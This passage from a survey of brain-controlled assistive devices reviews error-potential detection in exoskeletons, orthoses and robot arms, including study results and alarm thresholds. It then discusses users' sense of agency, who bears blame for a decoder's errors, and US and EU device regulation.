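Pan and colleagues chose the 150 values for their classifier by effect size, which is the difference between the averages for errors and for correct movements, divided by the typical spread. For example, a voltage that averages 6 microvolts after errors and 2 after correct movements, with a spread of 5, has an effect size of 0.8. They used only electrodes that ranked highly both for average voltages and for the changes in them.

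During the live test, the software examined the latest 0.9 seconds of EEG every 40 milliseconds. The team had raised the classifier's threshold for reporting an error from zero to 1.5, accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms. To filter out noisy stretches, the software measured the gap between the highest and lowest voltage at each electrode, averaged the six largest gaps and ignored the stretch if the average was unusually high. In the offline stage, this filter had raised the share of errors found from 49.0% to 60.4%, probably because the team no longer used up its six guesses on noise.

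The filter suits a student standing still, but a wearer who clenches their jaw when a cup starts to tip may produce the kind of noise that makes the software skip the error.

Chari and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both attribute the drop mainly to changes in EEG over time. The brain's response also varied within the live session, closely resembling the training data only in the second run of each pair. Fresh calibration might help, but unlike calibrating a muscle decoder, it would require the wearer to sit through many deliberate errors each time the software needed new examples. The winning software had learned from 60 errors by this student.

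### Results from other worn devices

Most other experiments with worn devices recorded the EEG first and tested the detector afterwards. *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit* (Tacca, Nassour and colleagues, 2022) used a sleeve that inflates to help bend the elbow. *A Comparative Pilot Study on ErrPs for Different Usage Conditions* (Meyer, Mangalore and colleagues) paired a one-joint arm exoskeleton with a mobile headset that has eight dry, gel-free electrodes.

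In *Design of a brain-machine interface for reducing false activations*, Soriano-Segura, Ortiz and colleagues studied false starts in assistive robots for the legs. Soriano-Segura et al. (2025) reanalysed those recordings with a neural network and added an experiment on false stops. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, Kumar, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used an arm exoskeleton that people controlled by imagining movement.

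None of the participants had a disability:

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacca and colleagues | 5 | Trace a path with the arm while the suit sometimes adds or withdraws help wrongly | 76.63% accuracy |
| Meyer and colleagues | 2 | Press a key for "up" or "down"; the exoskeleton sometimes does the opposite | 61.0% and 61.3% when worn; 66.8% and 70.9% when only watched |
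| Soriano-Segura and colleagues | 6 | Relax or imagine walking; a vibration announces a start | 65.85% accuracy |
| Soriano-Segura et al., same recordings | 6 | As above | 90.37% accuracy |
| Soriano-Segura et al., new recordings | 6 | Walk relaxed or imagine stopping; a vibration announces a stop | 87.96% accuracy |
| Kumar and colleagues | 8 | Keep imagining rest or a reach; the robot does the wrong thing if this fails | AUC of 0.77 |

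These figures can't be compared directly. Meyer et al. and Soriano-Segura et al. used equal numbers of errors and correct actions in their tests, so guessing would score 50%. In the soft suit, 30% of actions were errors, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 70% if the test data kept that proportion. The 0.77 is an AUC, not an accuracy, and on that scale 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

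The soft suit's errors could be detected about as accurately from elbow speed (77.52%) as from EEG (76.63%), and less accurately from muscle activity (68.73%). The suit already had motion sensors, which are much easier to use than an EEG cap. But the elbow also moves when the suit pushes it, so the motion result may partly reflect the error itself rather than the wearer's reaction.

The one-joint exoskeleton gave worse results when people wore it than when they watched it, even though wearers could feel the error as well as see it. Meyer and colleagues saw no typical ErrP in the average EEG of either wearer. They had chosen these two people because both produced clear ErrPs in a simpler test with a cursor. The result is therefore discouraging for this headset, but two people are too few for a firm conclusion.

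The leg exoskeleton results look the best but have a serious weakness. In every "error" the participant had been relaxing when the vibration came, and in every correct action they had been imagining a movement. A classifier could therefore tell the two apart by recognising the imagined movement, without detecting any response to an error. Soriano-Segura et al. got better results when they stopped filtering out frequencies above 10 cycles per second, which include the beta rhythm and much of the mu rhythm. Both rhythms weaken when people imagine moving. In real use, a false start would happen because a relaxed wearer's EEG had looked like imagined walking, and a detector relying on the same rhythms could then make the same mistake.

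The errors in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues were more realistic, because the robot went wrong when the software could no longer detect the command the participant was trying to sustain. The detector learned only from other people's EEG, so a new user would not need to provide examples of errors to train it. However, the researchers discarded 36% of the recordings because of eye movements or other large disturbances. A live device that ignored such moments would miss any errors in them.

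In the same experiment, a bar on a screen showed participants the decoder's current estimate while they tried to start a command. Failures at this stage produced no clear ErrP on average. Clear responses appeared only later, when the bar was gone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that people watching the bar had seen the failure coming. If so, lights that warn a wearer about a doubtful command could weaken the signal that an EEG detector needs.

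### A live test with people who have spinal cord injuries

*Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants steered a robot arm standing beside them by sliding one hand across a table. Eight participants had injuries in the neck or upper chest region of the spinal cord, and eight without an injury were matched to them for sex and approximate age. In 30% of trials, the robot stopped responding to the participant's hand and rose 5 centimetres. If the software then detected an error-related potential (ErrP), the robot came back down and the participant regained control.

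The software had been trained on data from 15 other people without disabilities, so participants could start without calibration. It checked the last 0.45 seconds of EEG every 18 milliseconds and raised an alarm when two checks in a row passed a threshold. The researchers adjusted this threshold for each person during the first three of eight blocks and based the results on the last five.

An error counted as detected only if an alarm came within 1.5 seconds and none had come earlier in the trial. By this measure, the software detected 46.9% of errors for the injured participants and 56.4% for the others. It also raised at least one false alarm in 28.1% and 22.1% of correct movements, respectively, even though each lasted only about two seconds. Participants never felt these false alarms because the robot reacted only to alarms that followed a real error, but a device outside the laboratory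 could not tell which alarms those were.

Detection was better than chance for only four of the eight injured participants, compared with seven of the eight uninjured participants. The other four injured participants had no clear ErrP. Lopes-Dias and colleagues later trained a classifier on each person's own EEG, which raised the average detection rate to 55.0% for the injured group and 71.5% for the uninjured group. Training on other people's data therefore explains only part of the difference between the groups.

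Lopes-Dias and colleagues doubt that the injury itself weakens the response, and note that distress, depression and anxiety can affect ErrPs. They had not assessed participants' mental health or medication. The three people with injuries highest on the spinal cord were all among the four without a clear response, but those four were also older, with an average age of 44 compared with 31 for the others. The group was too small to separate these explanations. A clinic could still test whether a person produces a usable ErrP before fitting a device that depends on it.

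### When errors are rare

Errors made up about 17% to 30% of actions in most of these experiments. A good device makes far fewer, and its alarms are then less trustworthy. If *r* is the share of movements that are errors, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

(*r* × *d*) / [*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*].

If a device makes 10,000 movements and 1 in 100 is an error, a detector with the average rates from Kim and Kirchner's marked windows (*d* = 0.959 and *f* = 0.008) would give about 96 true alarms and 79 false ones, so 55% of its alarms would be true. If 1 in 1,000 is an error, it would give about 10 true alarms and 80 false ones, so only 11% would be true.

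The live detectors do worse at low error rates:

| Detector | *d* | *f* | True alarms, 1 error in 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthosis, marked windows | 95.9% | 0.8% | 98% | 55% | 11% |
| Orthosis, live competition | 60% | 1.7% | 95% | 27% | 3% |
| Robot arm, live, people with spinal cord injuries | 46.9% | 28.1% | 45% | 2% | 0.2% |

An error rate of one in three is realistic for some brain-controlled devices. In Kumar and colleagues' second session, participants succeeded in sustaining a command only 67% of the time. ErrP detection is more useful on an unreliable device than on a reliable one, at least until errors become so common that users expect them. Soriano-Segura et al. kept errors to 30% because the response can weaken as people get used to errors.

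A device could also let *r* vary from moment to moment. Suppose an orthosis bends the arm although its decoder estimated only a 0.55 probability that the user intended "bend". If that probability is accurate, the chance of an error is 45%, and an alarm at the live competition's rates would be correct about 97% of the time. The same alarm would be correct only 27% of the time after a command with a probability of 0.99.

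### Why an alarm comes too late for a brief error

The orthosis finished its 250-millisecond reversal before most of the students' brain response appeared, at roughly 250 to 600 milliseconds. Pan and colleagues' software needed 800 milliseconds of EEG, about as long as the students took to squeeze the ball.

The competition's scoring largely left out this delay. Balanced accuracy made up 70% of the final score, and a time score made up the other 30%. The time score compared the true start of each error with the team's estimate of it and added a penalty for computing time. Pan and colleagues estimated the start by subtracting 800 milliseconds from the moment of detection, and their software took only about 20 milliseconds to compute a result. Their final score of 0.805 out of 1 therefore doesn't show that an orthosis could have reacted quickly.

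The robot arm of Batzianoulis and colleagues has the same limit. Participants released a joystick when they thought the arm would pass too close to an obstacle, and the decoder detected the ErrP an average of 0.76 seconds after the release. EEG is the slower way to stop a robot for someone who can use a joystick or a button, but it has more to offer people who can use neither.

One way around the delay is to announce a movement before making it. The leg exoskeleton of Soriano-Segura and colleagues cannot reverse a start command until it has completed a step, so wristbands vibrated two seconds before it moved. If the wearer had not wanted to walk, the software could in principle detect the brain's error response and cancel the start. The later neural network used 1.5 seconds of EEG and needed less than 0.2 seconds to process it, so detection just fits within the two seconds. But the warning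 also delays every correct command by two seconds, which may be acceptable when the wearer is setting off across a room but not when they want to stop at a kerb.

### Learning from errors afterwards

An error detected too late to correct can still help a device do better next time. In Batzianoulis and colleagues' first experiment, a robot arm moved back and forth past a wine glass, and eight people released the joystick if the arm seemed likely to come too close. Some accepted a narrower gap than others. In a second experiment, five more people used the robot to pick up objects and put them down among obstacles.

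The researchers gave each completed path a weight of 1 minus the probability of an ErrP, so a path with a 20% probability of an ErrP had a weight of 0.8. Inverse reinforcement learning then used the weighted paths to estimate how much space each person wanted around the obstacle, and the robot planned its next path accordingly. The researchers did not let the ErrP decoder steer the robot directly because, at 70% accuracy, the movements would have been inconsistent.

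This approach tolerates mistakes because the outcome doesn't depend on any single reading. In the simpler case of a majority vote, five independent readings that are each right 70% of the time give the right answer 84% of the time. In one case, the robot planned a sensible route between three similar paths even though the decoder had given them weights of 0.91, 0.81 and 0.35.

Once the robot had learned from three to five example paths, people corrected it much less often. In the first experiment, corrections fell from 60 in 224 movements (27%) to 9 in 336 (3%). In the second, they fell from 41 in 192 (21%) to 24 in 320 (8%). But the earlier movements used random settings, and the joystick corrections also changed the paths the robot learned from, so the drop doesn't show how much the EEG contributed. The EEG probably contributed something, because people whose ErrPs were harder to decode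 had to correct the robot more often.

All 13 participants were able-bodied, and about a quarter of the calibration movements seemed wrong to them. An orthosis that makes one error in 1,000 movements would learn mostly from false alarms. It would need to treat each alarm as weak evidence and change its behaviour only when alarms repeatedly followed the same kind of movement.

### When to intervene

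Deciding whether to act on an alarm takes the same comparison as deciding whether a wheelchair should override its driver. If *p* is the probability of an error, *L* the cost of ignoring a real one and *N* the cost of a needless intervention, the device should intervene when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *N*.

The threshold for *p* is therefore *N* / (*N* + *L*).

Suppose an elbow orthosis can respond to an alarm by pausing. In this invented example, a needless pause does 1 unit of harm, and letting the arm carry a hot drink the wrong way does 10. The orthosis should pause if an error is more than 9% likely. At the live competition's rates, if 1 movement in 100 is an error, an alarm means a 27% chance of an error, so the orthosis should pause. If only 1 in 1,000 is an error, the chance is 3% and it should keep moving. With an empty hand, ignoring an error might do only 2 units of harm. The threshold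 would then be 33%, and the orthosis should keep moving in both cases.

*L* should include only the harm that an intervention can still prevent. The reversals in the orthosis experiment were over before the software could raise an alarm, so *L* was close to zero and a pause would have been pointless even if the estimated probability of an error had been 100%. If the arm is still moving the wrong way after 0.8 seconds, stopping it may keep the drink from spilling.

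If a leg exoskeleton stops suddenly in mid-step, the wearer can fall. Suppose a needless stop does 20 units of harm and an unwanted step does 5. The exoskeleton should then stop only if an error is more than 80% likely. Even the detector with marked windows falls short of that when 1 step in 100 is an error, because only 55% of its alarms would be true. Finishing the step and then pausing with both feet on the ground might do only 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false. If that pause would still prevent most of the harm from walking on, the threshold falls to about 17%, and the same alarm would be enough to justify pausing. An abrupt stop may not be justified at any probability if it would make the wearer fall even when the alarm is true.

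## Whose action it was and who is responsible

Detectors and stop buttons prevent only some of the harm from wrong movements. When a movement injures somebody, people will want to know whose action it was. Suppose a woman with paralysed arms controls a robot arm through electrodes implanted in her brain. She wants the arm to keep holding a cup of hot coffee, but the decoder misreads her brain activity as a command to open the gripper, and the coffee spills onto a visitor's lap.

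Asking whether this was her action combines four questions: whether it felt to her like something she did, whether activity in her brain caused it, whether she could control it, and whether she is to blame. She might feel that she dropped the cup even though electrical interference opened the gripper, or feel that she had nothing to do with it even though the signal came from her brain. Neither feeling would determine whether she is to blame.

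### Where the feeling of control comes from

According to the comparator model, an influential account, the sense of agency (the feeling of causing and controlling an action) comes from comparing a predicted movement with the perceived one. When a person lifts a cup, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will look and feel. The movement feels like the person's own if the prediction matches what they perceive, but this feeling weakens if the movement comes late or goes the wrong way.

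Other accounts give more weight to inference after the event. If a person wanted something to happen and it happened, they conclude that they did it. Cue integration theory combines both kinds of account into one in which the feeling of agency draws on whatever evidence is available.

On either view, a brain-controlled device should weaken the sense of agency, because the user's muscles do nothing and so send back no sensations. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, tested this with healthy people who made a robotic hand press a key by imagining a movement of their own hand. The missing sensations did not appear to reduce the sense of agency, but poor control did. People who controlled the robotic hand better were also more likely to feel that it belonged to them.

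### Claiming and disowning a device's movements

*Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) discusses a concern raised by the researcher Pim Haselager. Brain signals are noisy and slow to decode, so designers add software that corrects the user's commands or completes the movement. Control can then pass between the person and the software without the person noticing. A wheelchair user may imagine the movement for "left" just as the chair's software steers left to avoid a door frame, and be unable to tell whether they or the software caused the turn. Users may therefore disown actions they caused or claim actions they did not. This could matter in court, where guilt often depends on what a person meant to do.

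Small experiments suggest that people readily claim control they don't have. In *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency* (2014), Vlek and colleagues used a sham brain-computer interface (BCI) that supposedly turned brain activity into the gestures of a virtual hand. It had no real connection to the hand, but participants still rated their control highly, according to Steinert and colleagues. *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, a thesis, reports higher agency ratings than in an earlier experiment that used a similar task without a BCI. People may be more prone to this illusion when they believe a machine is reading their brain, though a comparison between separate experiments is weak evidence for this.

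A working interface can produce the illusion too. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), 15 healthy people moved a cursor left or right by imagining clenching their left or right hand. The researchers sometimes delayed the cursor, reversed it or made it move at random. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control.

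In the first of two experiments, participants felt in control in 84% of trials when the cursor followed their decoded brain activity immediately. A delay of 3.75 seconds reduced this to 58%. When the cursor went the opposite way, they felt in control in 20% to 34% of trials, depending on the delay. In the second experiment, delays of up to a second made no detectable difference, although much shorter delays can weaken the sense of agency over ordinary movements.

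When the cursor moved at random, participants still felt in control in 39% of trials on average, with large differences between people. Their sense of control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction they had been told to aim for. After the researchers accounted for this, the quality of the decoded brain signal explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. Participants could even feel in control of a reversed cursor if the reversal happened to cancel the decoder's mistakes.

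Software that quietly corrects a user's errors could have the same effect. The user would feel in control because the arm kept reaching the cup, and might be unprepared when the software failed. However, participants in the cursor experiment kept their hands still, so they could rely only on what they saw. Someone wearing an orthosis may also feel the limb move.

### A hand that did the opposite

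Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, compared the roles of sight and feeling in the sense of agency of a man whose hands were paralysed after a diving accident. He had 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the right hand. A decoder distinguished four attempted movements: opening the hand, closing it, extending the thumb and bending it. A sleeve on his forearm then stimulated the muscles to move his own hand. Although his sensation was very limited, he could tell the stimulated movements apart without looking.

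During the experiment, a screen hid his arm and showed a virtual one in its place. A voice told him which movement to attempt. Once the decoder recognised the attempt, the system produced either that movement or, without warning, its opposite. It could do this with the virtual hand, the real hand or both. He then answered yes or no to the question "Are you the one who generated the movement?"

| Virtual hand | Real hand | Movements he claimed as his own |
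|---|---|---|
| As intended | Stimulation without movement | 93.8% |
| Opposite | Stimulation without movement | 5.2% |
| Still | As intended | 97.5% |
| Still | Opposite | 8.8% |
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
| Opposite | As intended | 68.9% |
| As intended | Opposite | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

The results fit the comparison account well. When the two senses disagreed, the man relied somewhat more on what he felt, so vision does not always dominate. Even so, when the virtual hand moved as he wanted but his real hand did the opposite, he claimed about half of the movements as his own.

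#### What the motor cortex recorded

The electrodes picked up neurons firing and slower changes in voltage, and both differed between intended and opposite movements. The difference appeared about 0.2 seconds after the start of the decoded attempt when he felt the movement, and at least 0.2 seconds later when he only saw it.

The signals also differed between movements he claimed and movements he disowned, but he mostly claimed the movements that went as intended, so this difference may partly reflect the match between intention and movement. Serino and colleagues therefore combined his answer and his confidence in it into a score, removed the effects of the match and of the type of movement, and tried to predict what remained. The slow signal explained at most 3% of the variation, and the firing of neurons gave no clear result. His motor cortex carried much more information about what the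 hand had done than about whether he felt responsible for it.

#### Effect on control

Feeling the hand move also changed how well the decoder worked during the same attempt. When the hand moved as he intended, the decoder's evidence for that movement was stronger (effect size 1.2). When the hand did the opposite, that evidence weakened and the evidence for the opposite movement grew. Seeing the wrong movement on the screen had no such effect. Once the muscles were stimulated, activity in the motor cortex resembled the movement the hand was making more than the one he was attempting.

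This is worrying for devices that move the user's own limb. If such a device opens the hand by mistake, the sensation of opening may make the brain activity look more like a command to open, just when the user is trying to close it. The researchers measured the decoder's output but did not test whether real errors last longer as a result.

Serino and colleagues also found that the decoder did better in trials where the man said he had made the movement, even when the combination of what he saw and felt was the same, though this was statistically clear in only one of the two mixed conditions. They suggest that the sense of agency improves control, but a stronger attempt could equally have produced both the clearer signal and his feeling that he had acted.

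#### What one participant can show

The analysis covered about 850 trials, enough to describe this man's responses precisely. His results show that a person can feel agency over movements made through a brain implant, and that wrong feedback can take that feeling away. They can't show how common this is, because he could have reacted this way even if only one user in twenty would. He was also not a random choice, since he had used the system for more than 800 hours.

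The choice of trials further limits the conclusions. Serino and colleagues discarded 40% of the 1,408 trials, mostly because the decoder had not recognised the attempt reliably enough. They also left out a session in which the participant reported trouble controlling the system and no sense of agency. In every remaining trial the decoder had decoded his attempt correctly, and the experimenters' program produced the error. A real decoding error may follow a weak or confused attempt, and a user might then be less sure whose fault it was.

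#### The state of the brain before the movement

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalyzed the same man's recordings from the 210 trials in which sight and feeling disagreed. His motor cortex had a rhythm of about eight cycles per second. Whether he later claimed a movement as his own depended partly on where this rhythm was in its cycle about a quarter of a second before the hand moved.

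Bertoni and colleagues found a similar relationship in 30 healthy people who imagined squeezing a hand to move a virtual one, and in ten who lifted a finger and watched a virtual hand copy it after a delay. This makes it less likely that the finding is peculiar to one man, although the rhythm was faster in the healthy participants. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet changed the rhythm to see whether the feeling changes too. If the rhythm does influence the feeling, two identical movements could feel different to the user for a reason unrelated to who caused them.

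In the analysed trials from the 30 healthy people, the interface was a sham, and participants were rating movements they had not caused. A user's sincere "I did that" or "that wasn't me" is therefore poor evidence of what happened. A recording of the brain signals and the decoder's output would be better evidence, though it would still need interpretation to show what the person wanted.

### The spilled coffee

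The woman with the robot arm would probably not feel that she had dropped the cup, because she saw the gripper open when she wanted it closed. She might feel differently if she had been about to put it down.

Her brain activity was still one of several causes of the spill. The gripper would have stayed closed without that activity. A better decoder would also have kept the gripper closed in response to the same activity, and a lid would have kept the coffee in the cup.

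Control is harder to assess because a person can control a movement in several ways. Steinert and colleagues distinguish executory control (giving the command that starts the movement), guidance control (steering it while it happens) and veto control (stopping it). They argue that an event counts as a person's action only if they started or guided it, so being able to stop it isn't enough.

The woman did not command the gripper to open, so she lacked executory control. She had no guidance control either, because there was nothing left to steer once the gripper had let go of the cup. A veto would have come too late, because coffee falls 30 centimetres in about a quarter of a second, while the system that Serino and colleagues used needed an average of 1.2 seconds to turn a new attempt into a command.

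Small changes to the story change the answers:

| What happened | Did it feel like her action? | Did her brain activity cause it? | Did she control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decoder misread "hold" as "open" | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Electrical interference opened the gripper | Probably not | No | No |
| The arm's software put the cup down badly, just as she imagined putting it down | Quite possibly | No | No |
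| She decided to pour coffee on the visitor, and the arm obeyed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Why she seems not to be to blame

A person normally deserves blame for a harm only if they intended it or had enough control to avoid it. The woman intended the opposite and had no control when the gripper opened. It makes no moral difference that the signal came from her brain. Someone who falls when a stair gives way isn't to blame for hurting the person they land on, even though their body caused the injury.

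Intention without control would not be enough either. Steinert and colleagues use a standard example from the philosophy of action, in which a man intends to shoot a sheriff, becomes nervous at the thought, and fires because his finger cramps. He wanted the result, but the shot wasn't his action. In the same way, spilling the coffee would not be the woman's action if she briefly wanted to tip it over a rude visitor and was so shocked by the idea that her brain activity changed and the gripper opened.

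People with working arms can imagine a movement safely, because imagining it doesn't move the hand. A decoder that responds to imagined movement removes some of that protection. Steinert and colleagues distinguish thoughts that simply occur to a person from mental acts, such as deliberately imagining a movement, and would hold users responsible only for mental acts they can control well enough. They also point out that people find it hard to suppress thoughts on demand. A rule that users must never imagine opening the gripper while it holds coffee would therefore be unfair.

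When the harm is deliberate, the law may excuse too much. The American Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement. Steinert and colleagues argue that a literal reading of this definition would not cover using one's thoughts to make a separate robot arm pour coffee on a visitor. They propose that the law should count mental acts that affect the outside world, but warn that this would limit freedom of thought for people who use such devices.

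#### Whether choosing to use the device makes her responsible

The argument so far covers only the moment when the gripper opened. Earlier, the woman chose to have the arm hold hot coffee near a visitor. She had full control over that choice and knew that the arm sometimes made mistakes. Steinert and colleagues note that the law might treat a user as negligent for using a brain-computer interface if the harmful event was foreseeable.

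This reply works in some cases. A driver with uncontrolled seizures can be to blame for a crash that happened while they were unconscious, because they should not have been driving. But foreseeability alone is not enough to make someone negligent. If it were, anyone who knew their device's error rate would be negligent every time they switched it on, because they could foresee that it would go wrong some day. The risk must also be unreasonable, given how bad the harm would be, how easily the user could have prevented it and what they would have had to give up to do so.

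Suppose the arm drops one cup in 200, and the woman has coffee with a visitor twice a week. She should expect a spill about once every two years. A lid costs almost nothing, and either using one or asking the visitor to sit a little further away would prevent most burns. She bears some of the blame if she knew the risk and refused to take either precaution, but probably none if she used a lid and it came off. To avoid the risk completely, she would have to stop drinking coffee with other people, which is far more than anyone asks of a person whose hands shake.

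How much blame she bears also depends on what she knew and what alternatives she had. A user who has heard only that the arm is "95% accurate" may not know how often it lets go of a cup. The woman may have no other way to lift a cup by herself, whereas someone without paralysis who flies a brain-controlled drone over a party for fun could choose not to. It also matters that the visitor did not choose the device and may not know about its errors. A short warning would let them decide where to sit.

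### Maker, clinician or no one

The maker and the clinician each deserve blame only if they failed to do something they should have done. If the user is not to blame, it doesn't follow that somebody else is.

The maker had more control over the error than anyone else, but only months or years before it happened. It may have known that the decoder confused "hold" with "open" when users were tired. It could perhaps have required a stronger signal to open the gripper around a full cup than around an empty one. If the maker knew about the problem and had an easy remedy, it is to blame for not including that remedy, even though it intended no harm and had never heard of this visitor. If the remedy would have made the gripper so hard to open that users could not put anything down, leaving it out may have been reasonable.

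The clinician's responsibility depends on their part in setting up the arm. They may have chosen the threshold for opening, or trained the woman only with foam blocks and never mentioned hot drinks. A clinician who followed sound instructions and explained the risks can't be blamed for a flaw in software they had no means of examining.

Several people can share the blame. The maker may have hidden the error rate while the woman ignored spills she had seen herself, and her fault does not cancel the maker's. If everyone took reasonable care and the decoder made one of its rare errors anyway, no one is to blame for the burn.

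But the visitor still has a burn, and someone may owe them help or compensation. Steinert and colleagues appeal to the principle that people may introduce a new danger only if somebody will answer for the harm it does. That can mean paying for the damage, and it doesn't require guilt. Whatever a country's product liability law says, there is a good moral case for asking the maker to pay, since it profits from the device and can spread the cost over all its customers. Making the user pay for blameless accidents would make independence more expensive for her than for other people.

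### When users blame themselves

Users may feel guilty whether or not they are responsible. Some people who used Chang and colleagues' wearable gripper spoke louder after an error, as if they had given the command badly. Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues (2019) studied a situation closer to the coffee case in *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements*. They analysed data from 29 healthy women who wore virtual-reality headsets and saw a virtual arm in place of their own. The arm reached for a button when a participant imagined the movement, when she looked at a flickering button, or automatically while she only watched.

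The arm occasionally knocked an object, such as a vase or a coffee cup, off the table and broke it. The program caused these accidents at random, so participants could not control them in any of the three conditions. They still felt more responsible when they had moved the arm by imagining the movement than when they had looked at a button or only watched. Looking at a button gave them a greater sense of agency than watching did, but did not detectably increase how responsible they felt.

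Two users with equally little control over an accident could therefore feel different amounts of guilt because their devices read different brain signals. Such guilt is not evidence of fault. The participants broke only virtual objects and hurt nobody, so the experiment can't show how strongly a disabled user would react to burning a friend.

Some distress after an accident is appropriate even without fault. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road will feel worse than a passenger, and most people would find it strange if the driver didn't. Philosophers call this agent-regret. The woman may reasonably feel it, apologise to the visitor and help with the burn without accepting that she did anything wrong.

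Self-blame does harm when it leads a user to mistake the cause. A user who thinks she failed to concentrate may practise harder instead of reporting a faulty decoder, and the maker may then leave the fault unfixed for other users. She may also stop inviting visitors. Because users tend to blame themselves, makers and clinicians have reason not to treat an apology as an admission, and to check the device's records before advising the user to try harder.

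## What makers and researchers owe the user

A maker's legal duties start long before an accident and, in the United States, depend first on the device's risk class. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes and has put powered leg exoskeletons in the middle one, class II. Powered arm prostheses that move several joints at once are in the same class, according to the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules. Gaffney (2015) reports in *FDA Says it Will Regulate Robotic Exoskeletons* that Ekso Bionics thought its exoskeleton was a low-risk device, exempt from review before sale, until the FDA told it otherwise in December 2014.

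### Before an exoskeleton goes on sale

Class II devices must meet special controls, requirements that FDA writes for a specific type of device. In its order for leg exoskeletons (Federal Register, 2015), FDA gives "unintended movement" and stoppage as examples of malfunctions that can harm the user. It lists 11 measures against such malfunctions, including software checks, tests for radio interference, training and labelling.

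The maker must show that the exoskeleton's commands and safeguards still work in the worst expected conditions and after simulated wear. Clinical tests must account for how much supervision the user needs and where the device will be used, including obstacles and terrain. After training, the clinician, the user and any companion must be able to use every safety feature and recognise where it is safe to walk. The labelling must summarise the conditions of the clinical tests and any harm that occurred during them.

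None of the controls limits how often an exoskeleton may move wrongly. They don't require a manual override either, since the maker has to test one only "if present".

The rules for devices controlled by brain signals are looser on this point. In 2021, the FDA created a category for the IpsiHand, which moves a stroke patient's hand in response to EEG. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, describes the device as designed for clinic or home use. The order in the Federal Register (2023) lists "unintended motion leading to injury" as a risk, but the only measures it assigns to that risk are software verification, validation and hazard analysis. Clinical tests must show that the EEG signal "can be translated into intended motion", but the order sets no minimum success rate. The labelling must describe the typical sensations of treatment but need not state how often the decoder is wrong.

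A reasonable argument against a fixed limit on the error rate is that it would be too strict for some devices and too lax for others, since an unwanted twitch of a resting hand does much less harm than a knee that gives way. A duty to publish the rate, with missed and unrequested movements counted separately, would avoid this problem.

### After something goes wrong

US federal regulations require a maker to report to FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). The deadline is five working days if the public needs urgent protection. The maker must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause.

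The malfunction rule matters because most wrong movements hurt nobody. A university policy, UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of serious harm from a recurrence "is not remote". An exoskeleton that shut down while a therapist was holding the patient could meet that test, even if the patient sat down unhurt.

According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres must also report a death to FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker, within ten working days. They don't have to report malfunctions. Private homes are not among the facilities listed, and FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* describes reports from patients and caregivers as voluntary.

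Makers of eligible devices may combine malfunctions into quarterly summaries, but they must still report each death and serious injury individually. FDA's *Product Classification* lists powered exoskeletons as eligible. According to FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, each summary covers one model and one set of problem codes. If a maker gave an unwanted step and a failed battery check the same general code, readers of the summary could not tell them apart.

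Under eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provisions*, FDA can also order a maker to study a class II device after it goes on sale if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. FDA used this power for the ReWalk.

### Technical standards

Standards give makers a detailed way to meet general legal requirements. Which standard applies depends on whether the robot has a medical purpose. ISO 13482 covers service robots, and its current edition dates from 2014. As of June 2026, ISO listed a second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The draft excludes medical and industrial robots, according to its entry at the Serbian standards institute (ISS), *naSRPS EN ISO 13482*.

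IEC 80601-2-78, published in 2019 and amended in 2024, covers medical rehabilitation robots that physically help patients with impaired movement. It applies to an exoskeleton prescribed after a spinal cord injury, while a similar frame that helps healthy walkers climb hills would fall under ISO 13482. Prosthetic limbs and electric wheelchairs have their own standards.

### European rules in December 2026

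The European Union has four relevant laws, but only one of the newer texts is fully in force:

| Law | Main duty for unintended movement | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Reduce risks as far as possible, test clinically, report serious incidents | Applies, with transition periods for some older devices |
| Machinery Regulation | Prevent unexpected starts and make sure stop commands work | Applies from 20 January 2027; the older Machinery Directive applies until then |
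| AI Act, rules for high-risk products | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, declare accuracy | Does not yet apply to medical devices |
| New Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

The Medical Device Regulation covers products meant to compensate for a disability, so it applies to most assistive robots. Makers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health.

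Makers must also report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk. This duty suits decoders particularly well. If a prosthetic hand began dropping twice as many cups after a software update, its maker might have to report the increase before anyone was burned.

Machinery law adds to these rules where its safety requirements are more specific. The Machinery Directive already requires that a machine not start unexpectedly and that nothing prevent it from stopping once someone has given the command. Under the new regulation, software that keeps learning must also not take the machine beyond its defined task and range of movement.

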